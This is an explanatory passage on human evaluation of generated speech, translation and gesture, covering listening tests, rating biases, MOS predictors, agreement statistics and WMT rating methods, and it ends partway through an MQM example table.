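# Human rating of generated speech, text, images, music and motion, and why automatic metrics disagree with it

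## What raters are asked when no answer is correct

Generative systems turn an input, such as a sentence, a prompt or a recording, into speech, translated text, a story, an image, music or movement. Developers judge the outputs with user studies, in which people rate or compare them under a set procedure, and with automatic metrics, which are scores a program computes without new human ratings. User studies are expensive and do not give exactly the same numbers when repeated, so metrics are in steady demand. But *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) still treats human evaluation as the standard that a metric has to match.

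### One sentence, many good versions

People can speak, translate or gesture along with the sentence "You could have called me first" in several ways, none of them wrong. An actor can say it as a reproach or a joke, and can stress "called", "me" or "first". A French translator has to choose between *tu* and *vous*, and between *appeler* and *téléphoner*. A speaker can lift an open palm on "could", mime a telephone at the ear, or keep both hands still.

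In these tasks, the input holds less information than the output. *Integrated Speech and Gesture Synthesis* (2021) notes that text has a far lower information rate than a sound wave and a stream of joint positions, so the system has to supply the rest. Many outputs can therefore fit the same input, which is known as the one-to-many problem. This means the tasks have no single correct answer like that of an arithmetic exercise.

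A researcher can still record one actor and measure how far a system's gestures are from the recording. But if the actor raised the left hand and the system raises the right, the error is large, although the gesture may be just as good. A system that holds both hands at half height gets a smaller error and looks worse. *Learning Speech-driven 3D Conversational Gestures from Video* (2021) reports that a lower error on held-out recordings did not always mean better gestures. In *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024), a proposal for shared testing of gesture systems, Nagy, Voss and colleagues call such error measures fundamentally flawed because gestures vary so much from person to person.

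Translation has the same difficulty in a milder form. Human translations of one text can differ considerably in quality, according to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that when people rated professional translations alongside machine translations in a yearly competition, the professionals ranked between eleventh and thirteenth of 19 from English to Chinese, and first from English to Japanese.

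### Four aspects of quality

Raters asked only "Is this good?" interpret "good" differently, so studies usually ask about one aspect at a time.

| Aspect | What it covers | Sample question | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | How much the output looks, sounds or reads like something a person made | "Does the motion resemble a real human?" | One output |
| Rhythm | How well its timing matches the beats or stresses it should follow | "Which video has better synchronisation of gestures and speech rhythm?" | One output with its speech or music (two, if the question asks for a comparison) |
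| Fit to the input | How well it matches what the system generated it from | "How appropriate are the gestures for the speech?" | One output with its input |
| Diversity | How much a system's outputs differ from one another | "How varied are these ten clips?" | A set of outputs |

Nagy and colleagues collected the questions on naturalness, rhythm and fit from published gesture studies; the question on diversity is an illustration. Diversity can only be judged across several clips. A system that answered every input with the same excellent clip would do very well on naturalness but have no diversity, while random movement would be diverse but useless. *Audio2Gestures* (2021) therefore reported realism and diversity together, and found that a rival system matched its own on realism but varied less.

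An output can also be natural without fitting its prompt. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023) gives the example of an image score calculated without the prompt, so that a good picture of an ant would score the same if the prompt had been "elephant". Raters can also confuse these qualities, and some studies hide part of the output to prevent this. For *Gelina* (2025), a system that produces speech and gesture together, 96 participants worked on three separate tasks, rating the voice from sound alone, the gestures from silent animation, and the synchrony of the two from video with sound.

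### Rating formats

The rater hears or sees one output and rates it on a five-point scale from bad to excellent. The average over raters is the mean opinion score (MOS), the usual measure in speech research.

A 0–100 slider works the same way with finer steps. The translation competition's guidance to annotators defined 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect".

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and says which is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. Raters don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, and ten systems make 45 pairs.

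Raters can also highlight each error and grade its severity. Under MQM, a scheme for translation, a minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. Raters can combine formats, and most annotators in the competition marked errors first and then set the slider.

Scores from different rating formats cannot be converted into one another. Nagy and colleagues looked closely at 12 recent gesture papers and found five formats and no standard wording for the questions. They concluded that readers cannot compare scores across papers.

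### What an average assumes

Ratings are ordinal data, meaning that a 4 ranks above a 3 and a 3 above a 2, but the two steps may not be equally large. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that replacing the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would preserve the same information.

Replacing the labels in that way can change which system has the higher average. Suppose four listeners all give system A a 3, and give system B a 2, a 2, a 2 and a 5. System A wins by 3.0 to 2.75. With the new labels, A averages 7 and B averages 11.75, so B wins, although no listener has changed their opinion. Averaging ratings means assuming that the steps between them are equal, or nearly so. This assumption cannot change the winner if, at every point of the scale, one system has at least as many ratings at or above that point as the other. It matters when two systems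 are close and listeners are split on one of them.

Syiem and Velloso cite evidence that assuming the points on a rating scale are evenly spaced can produce false findings, hide real differences and reverse the order of two groups. They recommend cumulative link models, which estimate from the data where the boundary between one rating and the next lies. Few researchers use these models. In a sample of 94 papers from the 2024 edition of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 10 analyses that used them and 84 that used t-tests, which compare averages. The dispute is old and still open. Defenders of averaging argue that a sum over several related questions is suitable enough for ordinary statistics. That argument may not apply to a mean opinion score, which averages many people's answers to one question.

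### Families of automatic metric

The oldest metrics compare an output with a reference, a human-made output for the same input. BLEU, for translation, measures how many short word sequences the two share, so a good translation that uses different words loses points. Lan and colleagues describe this as a general weakness, because a few references cannot cover all the good outputs of an open-ended task.

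Other metrics compare the distribution of outputs with that of human-made examples. A neural network called an encoder turns each output and each example into a list of numbers, and the program measures how far apart the two collections are. The best known of these metrics, the Fréchet distance, uses only the mean and covariance of each collection. These metrics don't need a reference for any particular input, but they can't score a single output.

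Trained predictors learn from past human ratings to estimate new ones. COMET does this for translation and DNSMOS Pro for speech.

An AI judge is a language model, sometimes one that also takes images, sound or video, that uses a set of criteria to give an output a score or a preference. It adapts to almost any task, but *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) reports that small changes to the prompt can alter its scores and that longer texts tend to score higher.

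### Measuring agreement between a metric and people

To test a metric, researchers collect human ratings and metric scores for the same outputs and calculate how far the two agree. Often they use a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which goes through every pair of systems. A pair is concordant if people and the metric put the same system ahead, and discordant if they do not. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

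Suppose people rank five systems A, B, C, D, E, and a metric ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten possible pairs, the metric reverses two, A with B and D with E. Eight pairs are therefore concordant and two discordant, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. Unlike tau, Pearson's correlation accounts for how far apart two systems are, but Lavie and colleagues note that it assumes a linear relation between the two scores and that outliers can distort it.

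Tau is very coarse when there are few systems. Three systems make three pairs, so tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and a random order has a one in six chance of a perfect score. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, reports only values of 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33 for the two separate tasks, and most are 1.00. The study takes this as a sign that metrics rank systems reliably, but the evidence is weak because tau with so few possible values cannot distinguish a good metric from a lucky one.

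Researchers can measure agreement between human and metric scores across systems or across single items. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Both use one table of human scores and one of metric scores, each with a row per item and a column per system. System-level agreement is the correlation between the two tables' column averages. Item-level agreement is the average of the correlations between matching rows.

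Metrics usually judge whole systems more accurately than single items, because errors on single items partly cancel in an average over hundreds of them. A metric's rank can also differ between the two tasks. Among the 45 or so metrics in the translation competition, the language model GPT-4.1, acting as an AI judge, tied for first on systems, with an accuracy of 0.849 at picking the better of two. On single passages it ranked 18th, with 0.489. The simple metric chrF, which counts shared letter sequences, ranked fourth on systems and second on passages. GPT-4.1 would therefore be a good choice for comparing translation systems but a poor one for comparing two translations of the same paragraph.

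Item-level figures depend on how the researcher groups the scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists three options: comparing outputs for the same item, comparing outputs of the same system, or pooling everything. Pooling can make a metric that only detects hard inputs look better than it is. Lavie and colleagues checked for this with a control that scored each translation from the source text alone. When they compared only translations of the same passage, the control reached just 0.193.

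Ties are another problem. If raters place 100 items on a five-point scale, at least 20 must share a rating, and Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond correlation* that researchers still dispute how well rank correlations handle ties.

### How far raters agree with one another

Two raters who choose labels at random will sometimes agree, so measures of agreement between raters subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa is

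kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and it takes chance agreement from how often raters used each label. Suppose raters call outputs "good" or "bad" and agree 90% of the time. If they use the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If 90% of all labels are "good", chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea, allows a different number of raters for each item, and in its ordinal form counts a 1 against a 4 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. A low value need not mean careless raters. Elangovan and colleagues observe that a question such as how readable a text is depends on the reader, and that different answers may all be sincere.

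Disagreement among raters limits how closely a metric can match their average ratings. Each average combines the opinion that raters share with noise from the few people who rated the item, and even a perfect metric could predict only the shared opinion. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the resulting ceiling on Pearson's correlation, which is the square root of the fraction of variance in the average ratings that comes from the shared opinion. If noise makes up 36% of that variance, no metric can be expected to exceed √0.64 = 0.8. The formula implies a lower ceiling when the items are close in quality, because the shared opinion then varies less between items.

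Cumlin applied this to DNSMOS Pro and 2,500 speech clips with five ratings each. The metric correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.873, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clean recordings alone it reached only 0.621, but the ceiling there was 0.816, so the ratings account for part of the apparent failure. The ceiling can be far lower in other collections. In SOMOS, a set of speech clips with about 18 ratings each, two random halves of the ratings correlated at only 0.28, so a perfect metric would reach about 0.53, the square root of 0.28, against the average of either half. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), on how authentic images look, also uses this square root and lowers the ceiling further when versions of the same model give different results.

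A metric can agree with one human rater better than a second human rater does. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, scored human raters as if they were metrics, and the best metrics often ranked level with them or higher. They urge caution in reading this as parity, and Elangovan and colleagues give one reason. They had people and a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, the model's majority answer agreed with the human majority at an alpha of 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people themselves. The model's overall result was raised by items where fewer than four in five people agreed, on which alpha was 0.37 for the model and 0.04 among the people. On items where everyone agreed, the model still gave a different answer 11% of the time. The same pattern appeared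 in ratings of summaries.

Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, recommend comparing a metric's agreement with people to the agreement between raters on the same material. On chemical texts, which the translation metrics had not been trained on, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83. On many sets of ratings that would be close to the limit set by human agreement, but here the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.96.

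## Synthetic speech: opinion scores from listening tests

Developers of text-to-speech systems rate synthetic voices with the mean opinion score (MOS), a method they borrowed from the telephone industry. ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), a standard from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes how to measure people's opinions of the sound on a telephone line. The standard, known as P.800, is still in force.

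### The test, step by step

In the basic P.800 test, a listener hears one short recording and answers one question about it. The Danish laboratory FORCE Technology sells P.800 testing, and its service description, *ITU-T P.800 methods*, lists three possible questions, about the quality of the speech, the effort of understanding it, and its loudness. Each test uses only one. To rate quality, the listener chooses 1 (bad), 2 (poor), 3 (fair), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent). The laboratory uses 32 listeners with no special training.

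A synthetic voice can be perfectly clear and still sound like a machine, so researchers usually ask listeners how natural it sounds. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test procedure for synthetic Pashto, tells listeners to "Rate how natural the speech sounds, as if from a native target-language speaker" and to disregard mispronunciations. The plan is for 16 native speakers to rate clips of 50 sentences, chosen to include sounds typical of Pashto. The file names don't show which system made each clip.

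A system's MOS is the average over the ratings of all its clips. Researchers report it with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly

MOS ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the ratings) / √(number of ratings)

With a standard deviation of 0.9, 100 ratings give a margin of ±0.18 and 400 give ±0.09, so halving the margin takes four times as many ratings. These margins assume the ratings are independent, but ratings by the same listener tend to be similar, so the true margin is usually wider.

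### Moving the test out of the laboratory

ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach*, or P.808, adapts the test for people who take part through an online platform, at home and on their own devices. ITU published it in 2018 and revised it in 2021. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, wrote a program that runs it. In place of a quiet room and an experimenter, it relies on a series of checks:

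1. The worker answers questions about hearing, language and listening device.
2. The worker hears four pairs of clips and picks the better one in each, which is difficult in a noisy room. A pass is valid for 30 minutes.
3. A short test checks that the worker is wearing both earphones.
4. The worker rates about 12 clips. Mixed in with them are a trapping question, which shows whether the worker is paying attention, and a "gold" clip whose quality the researchers already know.
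5. The program drops sessions in which the worker skipped part of a clip, failed a check or gave almost everything the same rating. It averages the rest.

Naderi and Cutler's online scores correlated at 0.954 with those of a P.800 laboratory test on the same 200 recordings, which covered 50 kinds of damage to the signal. Both tests collected 96 votes per kind. They then ran a test of noise-removal programs on five separate days, with new raters each time. The programs' scores rose and fell together from day to day. Subtracting the score of the untreated noisy speech from each program's score raised a measure of agreement between the five runs from 0.719 to 0.907, so the differences within a test were more repeatable than the scores themselves.

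The checks also seem to work. Agreement across the five runs was 0.705 among workers who passed the gold question and 0.063 among those who failed it. The groups differed in size, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the question helps.

### Listeners stretch the scale

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale however good the voices are, so in a test with only good voices, the least good get low scores. Researchers call this range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured it in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, using clips from 187 systems, including some recordings of real people, that listeners had already rated in one large test. They had new listeners rate only the best-rated half of the systems, then repeated this with the best quarter, eighth and sixteenth. A total of 200 native English speakers took part,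 each in only one test.

| Systems in the test | Largest fall in a system's MOS | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original order of the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

In the original test, no listener gave a rating of 1 to any clip from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, many clips got a 1, and one system's average score fell by 1.28 points. That drop is too large to be due to chance, because each original score was an average of 304 ratings and was unlikely to be off by more than 0.1 or 0.2 points. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since high ratings remained more common than low ones even in the smallest test.

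The narrower tests also separated the systems better. Among the 55 pairs formed by the top 11 systems, the original test found two significant differences and the smallest test found 25. Part of this increase may come from Cooper and Yamagishi's correction for the number of pairs, which makes each difference harder to establish in a test with more systems. The order of the top 11 also changed a great deal, but only between systems whose scores did not differ significantly in the original test.

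Adding better systems to a listening test can also lower the scores of the others. In 2022, as Cooper and Yamagishi recount, Le Maguer and colleagues had listeners rate three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a long-running speech synthesis contest, alongside four modern neural ones. The older systems kept their order, but their scores fell by a full point and a significant difference between two of them disappeared. Le Maguer, King and Harte later concluded from four experiments based on the same contest that people treat the MOS as an absolute score when it is a relative one, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary by ADAPT, the research centre where two of them worked.

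Google reported a MOS of 4.53 for its Tacotron 2 system in 2018. Other researchers reported 4.20 for it in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests used different listeners, sentences, training data and scale steps, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from comparison with stronger systems. A new system that scored 4.2 in 2022 therefore did not necessarily sound worse than Tacotron 2 had in 2018.

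### One set of clips, several rankings

Even for the same systems, the result depends on who listens and what the researchers tell them. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (2023), Chiang, Huang and Lee ran more than ten tests on the same 200 clips. The clips were of 50 sentences, each spoken by three systems (FastSpeech2, Tacotron 2 and VITS) and by a human. Nine people rated every clip in each test. The table shows some of the results, with the best of the three systems in bold. The margins are around 0.1.

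| Test | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, any worker | 3.70 | 3.62 | **3.78** | 3.86 |
| Same, good work record | 3.70 | 3.61 | **3.74** | 3.74 |
| Same, and passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | **3.96** | 4.16 |
| Good work record, UK only | 2.64 | 2.87 | **3.17** | 3.71 |
| Prolific, US: rate naturalness | 3.06 | **3.23** | 3.14 | 3.96 |
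| Prolific, US: rate distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | **3.98** | 4.57 |
| Prolific, US: consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | **3.10** | 2.95 | 3.89 |

In one listening test, 90 workers with good records on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, heard ten pairs of clips, one synthetic and one human in each, and chose the more natural clip. More than half did not consistently choose the human recording. Only 29 chose it more than 70% of the time. Those 29 rated the speech synthesis system Tacotron 2 clearly above another, FastSpeech2, whereas the larger group had found no real difference between them.

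The wording of the question had a large effect on how VITS was rated. Raters who judged distortion scored it 0.78 above Tacotron 2, while raters who had to consider everything from fluency to noise scored it 0.15 below. VITS evidently produces a clean signal, but listeners who attend to intonation value it less. Some of the smaller changes in order are less certain because each Prolific test had only nine raters. An earlier group of nine US raters on Prolific answered the same naturalness question and scored VITS above Tacotron 2, at 3.12 to 3.02, so two small groups can disagree even when the wording is the same.

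The steps of the scale vary too. Chiang and colleagues surveyed 80 papers from Interspeech 2022, a major speech conference, and found nine that let listeners give half points, which makes nine options instead of the standard five. Most of the papers gave too little detail to repeat the test. Of the 80, 62 did not name the platform they used to find listeners, 68 did not explain how they screened them, and 51 did not give the instructions.

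### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to place items of known quality in the test. The best-known design of this kind, MUSHRA, comes from the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a standard for broadcasting and audio compression. The listener can play the original recording, labelled as the reference, and a set of unlabelled versions, and rates each version from 0 to 100. The unlabelled versions include the processed recordings being tested, the original itself, known as the hidden reference, and at least two anchors. The anchors are muffled copies of the original, one without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and the other without those above 7 kHz.

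Researchers also use the hidden items to identify careless listeners. They exclude anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. Because the listeners are experienced and the test is tightly controlled, 20 people are often enough.

MUSHRA suits synthetic speech less well than compressed audio. A compressed recording should sound exactly like the original, so any audible difference is a fault, but a synthetic voice has no single correct version to match. The standard also recommends anchors that resemble the faults of the systems in the test, and a muffled recording does not resemble a voice with the wrong intonation. In their guide for paper reviewers, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) say that no true MUSHRA test for synthetic speech exists because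 there are no suitable anchors. They call the versions in use "MUSHRA-like" and consider their scores as relative as a MOS. Even fixed anchors only partly solve this problem. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the proportion of good and bad samples although the anchors stayed the same. Le Maguer, King and Harte still recommended MUSHRA as more robust than the MOS until researchers develop something better.

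Another remedy is to let listeners hear the systems side by side. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a report on a language model that also produces speech, listeners heard five unnamed systems read the same text in random order, then scored each from 1 to 5. Each score had a full description, so a 4, for example, meant generally natural speech with slight awkwardness or an occasional robotic feel. P.800 also includes a comparison test, in which the listener rates one clip against another from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). Comparisons show finer differences than separate ratings, according to Cooper and colleagues, but they require many pairs, and a system's result depends on the systems it is compared with. Researchers can combine many such votes into one score per system, called a Bradley–Terry rating.

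A per-rater z-score subtracts each listener's average, so it removes the difference between generous and strict listeners. It cannot remove range-equalising bias, because all listeners give a system lower scores when the test includes better ones.

The easiest remedy is full reporting. Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of listeners, clips per system and ratings per clip, along with the question, the scale and its steps, and the statistical test. They also advise against copying a rival system's MOS from another paper. To compare systems, researchers have to include the rival in their own test, which means obtaining it and paying for the extra ratings.

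### Saturation

As synthetic voices approach human recordings, most clips get a 4 or a 5 and good systems get similar scores, an effect called saturation. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate to Differentiate*, had trained raters score 11 recent systems that can copy a voice from a short sample. All 11 scored between 4.75 and 4.88 for how accurately they spoke the text. Naturalness scores varied more, from 3.81 to 4.30, but eight of the 11 systems fell between 3.93 and 4.11.

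Listeners may still hear a difference between synthetic speech and human recordings when the two tie on this scale. Among Chiang's Mechanical Turk workers with good records, VITS and the human recordings both scored 3.74, but the workers who had passed the listening test rated the recordings 0.2 higher. Cooper and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two systems are equal, and suggest using harder test sentences or comparing the systems directly.

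In direct comparisons, listeners still find people more human-sounding than the best synthetic voices. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners chose between synthetic voices and actors in the role of a customer-service agent. When asked which sounded more human, they chose the synthetic voice only 19% of the time on average, and no system reached 50%. When asked which voice they would prefer in the conversation, they chose the synthetic one 36% of the time. One system, from Cartesia, was preferred about as often as the actor (49%), even though it sounded less human. Human-likeness results varied 0.82 times as much between voices of the same system as between systems, so a test with one voice per system may be comparing voices rather than systems.

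Three programs that predict MOS also scored the clips, and all three placed the actors below every synthetic system. With two of them, UTMOS and UTMOSv2, the clip with the higher score was less likely to be the one that listeners found more human.

### Programs that predict MOS

A MOS predictor learns from past listening tests to estimate a clip's average rating from the sound alone. UTMOS starts with an encoder already trained on large amounts of unrated speech, and it learned from the ratings of the 187 systems that Cooper and Yamagishi later retested. NISQA learned from telephone speech with noise and transmission faults, and DNSMOS from noisy recordings and cleaned-up versions of them, so neither was trained on synthetic voices.

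Cooper and colleagues recommend calling a MOS predictor's output "predicted MOS", because the score doesn't come from listeners, and advise researchers to choose a predictor trained on speech similar to what they are evaluating. *PashtoTTS-Bench* leaves out one predictor because it was trained mainly on ratings of English and Japanese speech and nobody had checked it on Pashto.

Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) altered speech in controlled ways to find out which faults affect automatic predictions of speech quality (*Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*). Fifteen native Japanese speakers rated the naturalness of 656 clips, and six predictors scored the same clips.

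In one group of clips, the researchers damaged recordings with clipping, noise or heavy MP3 compression. Listeners' scores fell from 3.49 to between 1.12 and 2.24. Five of the six predictors ranked the types of damage in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.96.

Another group had clean sound but wrong pitch accents. Japanese distinguishes some words by pitch. In Tokyo speech, *hashi* means "chopsticks" if the first syllable is high and "bridge" if the second is. The researchers used a synthesiser that let them swap high and low pitch in a chosen share of the phrases.

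| Phrases with swapped accents | Listeners | UTMOS | NISQA | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| 10–20% | 3.19 | 3.43 | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| 80–90% | 2.16 | 3.47 | 3.84 | 3.83 |

Listeners' scores fell by 1.84 points, but none of the six predictors' scores changed by more than 0.1. A developer who relied on any of these predictors could release a Japanese voice that gets most of its accents wrong and see no warning in the score.

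None of the six predictors was trained on Japanese speech, which may explain part of the failure. Takagi and colleagues note that researchers nevertheless use these predictors for many languages. They also suspect the ratings in the training data, which are single overall scores that don't show whether the intonation was right. Two predictors with the same design but different training data scored 0.750 and 0.964 at ranking damaged recordings, but they handled accents the same way.

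Takagi and colleagues also compared 20 speakers with unaltered voices. Listeners' ratings had almost no relation to how high a speaker's voice was (a correlation of −0.06). Five of the six predictors gave higher voices lower scores, with correlations from −0.53 to −0.79. The sixth, whose training data included singing, gave higher voices higher scores. Listeners preferred speakers whose pitch varied more (a correlation of 0.48), but the predictors' scores were barely related to pitch variation. A comparison of two systems by predicted MOS may therefore favour the one with the deeper voice.

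Predictors are least reliable for comparing good systems, which is where researchers now need them. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the predicted scores of the 11 systems lay within about 2% of one another, a gap comparable to the prediction error. The predicted ranking had little relation to the listeners' ranking, with a rank correlation on naturalness of 0.118 for UTMOSv2 and 0.091 for DNSMOS.

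One way to expose differences between speech systems is to have each one repeatedly copy its own output. The system first reads a sentence in the voice of a human sample, then reads it again using its own output as the sample, and so on for ten rounds. Small faults build up with each copy, and faster in weaker systems. In the first round, listeners rated Qwen3-TTS 4.27 for naturalness and GLM-TTS 4.07. In the tenth round, the scores were 3.79 and 1.44.

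Averaging UTMOSv2 scores over the ten rounds raised their rank correlation with listeners' first-round ratings from 0.118 to 0.464, and averaging DNSMOS scores raised theirs from 0.091 to 0.255. Averaging over five rounds worked about as well. The gain is promising but far from certain, because with only 11 systems, random rankings would typically give a correlation about 0.3 away from zero.

The method also rewards stability across rounds, although users hear only the first. IndexTTS2 had the highest naturalness in the first round, 4.30, but fell to 2.56 by the tenth, while CosyVoice3 fell from 4.04 to 3.18. Shen and colleagues add that the method needs more computing and may favour steady systems over expressive ones, and they recommend measuring diversity separately. The method also works only for systems that can copy a voice from a sample.

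Researchers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and predicted scores that correlate well with human ratings can still pick the wrong one. Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (September 2026) tested this for speech enhancement, the task of cleaning up noisy recordings, in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*. For each pair of systems, they compared the average human ratings and recorded a win, a loss or, if the averages differed by 0.125 or less, a tie. They did the same with the predicted scores and calculated how often the two results matched.

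Across two collections of clips, six predictors matched listeners' verdicts on between 9.4% and 76.8% of system pairs. Guessing at random between the three verdicts would match a third of the time. UTMOS had the lowest agreement, 9.4%, on a collection of real conversations, but it matched listeners on 72.8% of pairs in a larger collection with many kinds of distortion. The conversation figures are rough because that collection had only five systems, and so ten pairs. The larger collection had 23 systems, and the best predictor still gave the wrong verdict on about 23% of pairs.

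Rank correlation did not reveal these differences well. On the larger collection, UTMOS had a rank correlation of 0.902 with listeners and another predictor, Distill-MOS, had 0.755, yet both matched about 73% of the verdicts.

Averaging all six predictors raised agreement to 79.8% on the larger collection, but on the conversations it gave 40.8%, compared with 65.7% for the best single predictor. Kusunoki and colleagues then trained predictors further on a few hundred human ratings from the conversation collection. With ratings of the same speakers and systems, agreement reached 98.8% for Distill-MOS and 98.2% for a predictor called SCOREQ, but such ratings aren't available for a new system until listeners have taken a test. With ratings only of other speakers and systems, SCOREQ reached 85.9%, while Distill-MOS dropped to 44.2%, lower than before the extra training.

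## Machine translation: normalised scores and marked errors

Translation researchers have changed their method of human rating several times, while speech researchers have used the same five-point scale for decades. Most of the changes took place at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run a yearly competition between translation systems since 2006. Its organisers recruit people to score the entries, then publish the ratings.

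| Method | Used at WMT | What the rater does | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | up to 2016 | Puts several translations in order | – |
| Direct assessment | 2015–2023 | Gives one translation a score from 0 to 100 | An absolute score and a simple average |
| MQM | from 2020, for a few language pairs | Marks each error with a category and severity | Scores based on specific errors |
| Error span annotation (ESA) | from 2024 | Marks errors with a severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | Lower cost than MQM |
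| Contrastive ESA | 2026 | Does the same for several translations side by side | Less time and less noise |

The dates for the rating methods from direct assessment to ESA come from *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), in which Google researchers trained a metric on ten years of these ratings.

### Direct assessment and z-scores

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of ranking. Raters cannot compare whole documents from every system at once. If they compare only some systems, one that happens to be compared with strong rivals looks worse than it is, and researchers need a statistical model to correct for that. Direct assessment avoids both problems because the rater scores one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100, and the system's score is an average of these ratings.

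But most of the raters were not experts, and people use a slider differently. Researchers therefore converted each rating into a per-rater z-score:

z = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose a strict rater gives three translations 60, 50 and 40, and a lenient rater gives three others 95, 90 and 85. The strict rater's average is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the lenient rater's is 90 with a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets of ratings into 1, 0 and −1. The strict rater's 60 now counts for more than the lenient rater's 85, which is right if the two raters saw translations of similar quality.

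Z-scoring can remove real differences between systems when raters score different systems. Suppose rater X sees only system A and gives it 90 and 80, while rater Y sees only system B and gives it 60 and 50. X's average is 85 and Y's is 55, so each rater's z-scores are 0.71 and −0.71. Both systems now average zero, and the 30-point gap has disappeared. The raw scores don't show which system is better either, because X may be more generous than Y, but normalising assumes that the whole gap comes from the raters.

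Smaller imbalances distort the scores too. Two equally strict raters might both give system A 80 and system B 70, while one also rates a very bad system at 10 and the other a decent one at 60. B's z-score would then be 0.44 from the first rater and 0 from the second. In 2021, Rebecca Knowles showed in simulations based on real WMT data that the presence of very good or very bad systems could change the ranking of the others.

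Assigning translations at random helps on average but does not guarantee balance. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), who describe a tool for running such studies in *Pearmut*, warn that a pessimistic annotator may still see one system's translations more often than the others'.

A better remedy is to have all raters score some of the same items. If X gives these calibration items 75 on average and Y gives them 60, X is 15 points more generous. If that difference holds for other items, about half of the 30-point gap between A and B comes from the raters and half from the systems. Alternatively, each rater can score every system, so that a strict rater lowers all the systems' scores equally.

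*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes annotation tasks of about an hour, each mixing the outputs of several systems. Every annotator for a language also completed the same control task, which allows researchers to estimate how strict each person is. This takes a lot of annotator time. English–Japanese alone had 40 annotators, and so about 40 hours of duplicate work. The official ranking used the plain average of the raw scores, not z-scores, with two annotators for most passages.

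### Counting errors

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error, which gives a reason for the score that a single number from a slider does not. For example, a system might translate the German sentence "Die Sitzung wurde auf Dienstag verschoben, weil der Vorsitzende krank war", which means that the meeting was moved to Tuesday because the chairman was ill, as "The meeting was cancelled on Tuesday because the chairman was in an ill state", and leave out the full stop.

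| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cancelled on" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "in an ill state" | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

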